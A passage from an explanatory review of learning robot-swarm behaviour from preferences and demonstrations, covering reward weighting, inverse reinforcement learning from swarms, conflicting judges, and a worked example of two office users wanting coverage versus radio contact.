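| Stay inside a set area | 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.3% → 84.7% | 67.7% → 72.4% |
| Don't cross another boat's path dangerously | 80.6% | 99.3% | 85.3% → 89.5% | 38.6% → 45.0% |
| One boat for each attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 85.3% → 88.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% |

Telling the program which boat a label concerned made no difference for the simplest rule but a large difference for the other two. A crossing involves particular boats, and when a label covers the whole team, the program has to work out which ones.

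This comparison works poorly for goals that belong to the whole group. If all five boats bunch together and the judge marks them all as poor, the episode has no good boat to compare them with and adds nothing to the training. The same happens if all five are marked as good. A judge who cares about the shape of the whole formation would have to mark only some of the boats as poor for the program to learn anything.

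The judgements of the boats came from a script that ChatGPT wrote, not from people. The script applied the three rules to the log of each episode, and Kim and colleagues also used it to measure whether the trained boats satisfied the rules. They trained each reward model on 10,000 episodes, which a person would need about 28 hours to judge at ten seconds each.

They also changed some labels at random. With 10% of the labels wrong, the reward model still predicted between 91% and 99% of the preferences correctly, depending on the rule. They did not retrain the boats on these labels or test a second judge with a different rule. They list the inconsistency of large-scale human feedback among the problems their method doesn't solve.

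The choice of the weight λ mattered far more. In the results reported for two of the rules, the boats defended the island about as well as before at weights up to 5, but never succeeded at 25 and above. As the weight rose, the boats kept getting better at obeying the rule about staying inside an area, even when they lost every game. Obedience to the rule about one boat per attacker rose at first and then fell, probably because matching boats to attackers is part of defending the island, whereas staying inside the area sometimes works against it.

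Comparisons don't fix the scale of a learned reward, so the figure of 25 has no meaning outside this experiment. A designer adding preferences to a working swarm therefore has to try several weights and check the swarm's performance on both the original task and the new rule.

### Demonstrating the result

People can't easily demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do, but a program can sometimes learn from an existing swarm. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, recorded simulated swarms and inferred a reward that each member could work out from its surroundings. They proved that if the members are interchangeable, any two that observe the same thing can expect the same future reward, so one reward and one controller are enough for the whole swarm.

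In the main test, 200 particles moved across a square and kept turning towards the average heading of their neighbours. Each particle could observe only the angle between its own heading and that average. The inferred reward was high for small angles, and a swarm trained on it moved much like the original. This swarm did clearly better than one trained on a simple hand-written reward for near-perfect alignment. Using data from all the particles instead of one also improved the result.

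Šošić and colleagues do not establish when purely local rewards can reproduce a group's behaviour. Members that see only their neighbours might not be able to copy a swarm that was directed by a central controller. In practice, the method also requires an existing, working swarm to record.

Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) avoid that limit in *Show me what you want* by asking the user to demonstrate the result instead of the behaviour. The user marks where 20 robots should be at the end of the mission. The program describes the positions by each robot's distance to its nearest neighbour and to black or white areas on the floor. It sorts these distances by size, because it doesn't matter which robot stands where. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, it finds weights that favour the demonstrated positions over those its own swarms have reached. In the second, it designs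 a new controller for those weights.

With five demonstrations for each of four missions, the method did about as well in simulation as two methods that had the missions' real scoring formulas, but it used 50 times as many simulation runs. All three methods did worse on physical robots than in simulation. On the physical robots, they performed about equally on three missions, and the new method beat one of the other two on the fourth.

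In one mission, the robots had to spread out while avoiding three forbidden areas. The learned weights unexpectedly rewarded having a robot near each forbidden area, yet the robots mostly behaved well. When robots are spread evenly, a few will usually be near any given area, so the program may have learned an accidental feature of the demonstrations. The same weights might work badly in an arena with a different layout.

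Demonstrations from two people who disagree would have the same problem as pooled labels. The method turns a distance x into the number 10^(−2x/d), where d is the width of the arena. If one person places the robots a quarter of the width apart (0.32) and the other places them a twentieth of the width apart (0.79), the average is 0.56. A swarm can match that average by keeping its robots about an eighth of the width apart, which neither person showed, or by spreading out in half its runs and bunching up in the other half.

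People can sometimes train a small team of robots by demonstrating with one robot at a time. Mattson (2026), in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises a method in which one person controls each robot in turn, and reports results more than three times better than several other ways for a single person to teach a team. In earlier work, people compared swarm behaviours for similarity, and a program used their answers to search for new behaviours. The thesis is about teams with a single human supervisor, and combining preferences, corrections and demonstrations is still planned.

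### More than one voice

None of these swarm experiments trained the robots from several people who disagreed. The nearest test used one simulated four-legged robot. *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) describes a program that breeds controllers to reach a target behind a wall. The program's own score rewards getting closer to the target, so the controllers tend to walk the robot straight up to the wall and stop. Users can help by preferring controllers that head for one end of the wall.

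With two users, the program trains three neural networks: one on each user's preferences and one on both together. If the joint network reproduces every answer, the program assumes that the users agree and uses that network to rate controllers. Otherwise, it rates each controller with both users' individual networks, takes the higher rating, and multiplies it by its own score for the controller. A controller can therefore survive even if only one user likes it.

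In the report's tests, programs took the place of users, although the summary refers to two non-experts. The programs gave one answer a minute for half an hour, and each arrangement had 300 runs.

| Simulated users | Runs that got round the wall |
|---|---|
| One, who prefers the right-hand end | 17.7% |
| Two, who both prefer the right-hand end | 28.7% |
| Two, who prefer opposite ends | 8.3% |

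Two users who agreed did better together than one user alone. But if each had guided a separate run, at least one of the two runs would have succeeded about 32% of the time, so working together saved computation but didn't improve the chance of success.

Two users who disagreed got worse results than one user, although either end of the wall would have worked. Training three networks leaves less time for evolving controllers, which could partly explain this. But users who agreed lost nearly as much time and still did better than one user, so the conflict probably caused most of the drop in performance.

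The program was also slow to detect the conflict, even though it had a record of who gave each answer. It used the joint network 53% of the time when the users disagreed, compared with 69% when they agreed. The two users never judged the same controller, so their answers never contradicted each other directly, and one network could often fit both sets. Hornby and Bongard kept the questions separate to give the joint network more varied data. A few shared questions would probably have revealed the disagreement at once, because no network can predict opposite answers to the same question.

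Conflicting advice can also arise inside a single robot. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) describes robots that each have eight small learning programs, one for each direction in which the robot has a sensor. When another robot comes too close, each program recommends a direction of travel, and a fixed procedure called the council combines the recommendations. Using separate programs saves memory, and some swarm robots have as little as 2 kilobytes. Eight sensors that each report "clear" or "blocked" can produce 256 combinations, but eight separate programs need to store only 16 situations between them. If the sensors also reported which way the other robot was facing, there would be about 43 million combinations, but the separate programs would need to store only 72 situations.

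The council gives most weight to the recommended directions and some to their neighbours, then draws a direction at random in proportion to the total weights. This should produce compromises, but the eight directions are 45 degrees apart, and if the spread of 2 in the printed procedure is also in degrees, neighbouring directions get almost no weight. In that case, if four learners recommended left and four recommended right, the robot would choose either with equal probability. All eight learners receive the same reward afterwards, whichever of them the robot followed.

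In simulated foraging with 4 to 36 robots, the council often did about as well as a standard procedure for avoiding collisions, but it did worse when the arena had two home bases. Shtossel and Kaminka suspect that two bases make each learner's situation ambiguous and the combined choices inconsistent. The eight learners share one reward and disagree only about how to earn it, whereas two people with different goals would still disagree even if both knew exactly what every direction would lead to.

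### One judge wants the swarm spread out, the other wants it connected

Suppose the office buys ten small robots to search the building for lost parcels at night. Ada wants them to spread out and cover as much floor as possible. Ben wants every robot to stay in radio contact with the others, so that none goes missing. Ada and Ben judge three formations, and the scores below are their rewards.

| Formation | Ada | Ben |
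|---|---|---|
| Scattered, out of radio range | 5 | 0 |
| At the edge of radio range | 3 | 4 |
| Huddled together | 0 | 5 |

A method can learn from their judgements only if the robots' logs record the difference between the formations. With sensors that reach 6 centimetres, a robot at the edge of radio range would produce the same readings as one far beyond it. The 2011 method would therefore describe the two formations identically, and it could not learn to prefer one, however many labels Ben gave. Adding the strength of the radio signal to the log would solve this.

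Pooling then works quite well if all three formations appear in the clips. If Ada and Ben answer equally often with β = 1, the edge formation wins 55% of its comparisons with the scattered one and 61% of those with the huddle, so it gets the highest score. But a swarm early in training may only scatter or huddle. Ada and Ben split evenly between those two, so the reward model learns that spacing doesn't matter, and nothing guides the robots towards the edge formation, which both judges could accept.

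If the program estimates how much to trust each judge, a small imbalance in the early questions could decide whose ranking prevails, because with one judge on each side there is no majority. Suppose a colleague shares Ada's view and the reward model learns Ada's rewards. If Ben judges all three pairs equally often, the signed trust value that best fits his answers is about −0.7. The program then counts his vote for the edge formation over the scattered one as a vote for scattering. If negative trust were ruled out, the program would ignore Ben's votes instead of reversing them, and the robots would still scatter.

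If the program learns a separate reward for each judge, it can look for a formation that suits both. The edge of radio range has the highest sum (7, against 5 and 5) and the highest lower score (3, against 0 and 0), so the program chooses it whether it adds the rewards or protects the worse-off judge. As in the lobby, each judgement must be tagged with the judge who gave it, and the rewards must be on comparable scales.

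Running Ada's controller on five robots and Ben's on the other five would satisfy neither judge, because their goals concern the whole swarm. Ada's five would scatter, but they would cover much less floor than ten. They would also be out of contact, which is what Ben wanted to prevent.

If coverage and contact are explicit objectives, each label needs a tag for its objective instead of its judge. If the scores in the table measure these two objectives, and the weights are w on coverage and 1 − w on contact, the formations score 5w, 4 − w and 5 − 5w. The edge formation, which scores 4 − w, is best for any w between 1/4 and 2/3. If Ada wanted a weight of 0.6 and Ben wanted 0.3, the robots would use the edge formation either way. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, 2024) applies this kind of training to the coordination of several drones with different objectives.

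The agreement depends on the radios' range. With a shorter range, the robots would have to stay closer together, and the edge formation might score only 1 for coverage and still 4 for contact. It would then tie at best, and only if the weights were exactly equal. The pooled judgements would be evenly split on every comparison. No formation would be a good compromise between Ada and Ben any longer, whatever the program knew about them.

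The simulated expert of 2011 handled almost the same conflict with a rule that counted new ground only while the two robots were close together. Contact was a condition and coverage was the aim. Applied to the ten robots, this rule picks the edge of radio range with either radio, and nobody has to choose a weight. But it gives Ben's concern priority however much floor is left uncovered. With the shorter range, Ada's reward falls from 3 to 1, and the rule still picks the edge of radio range.
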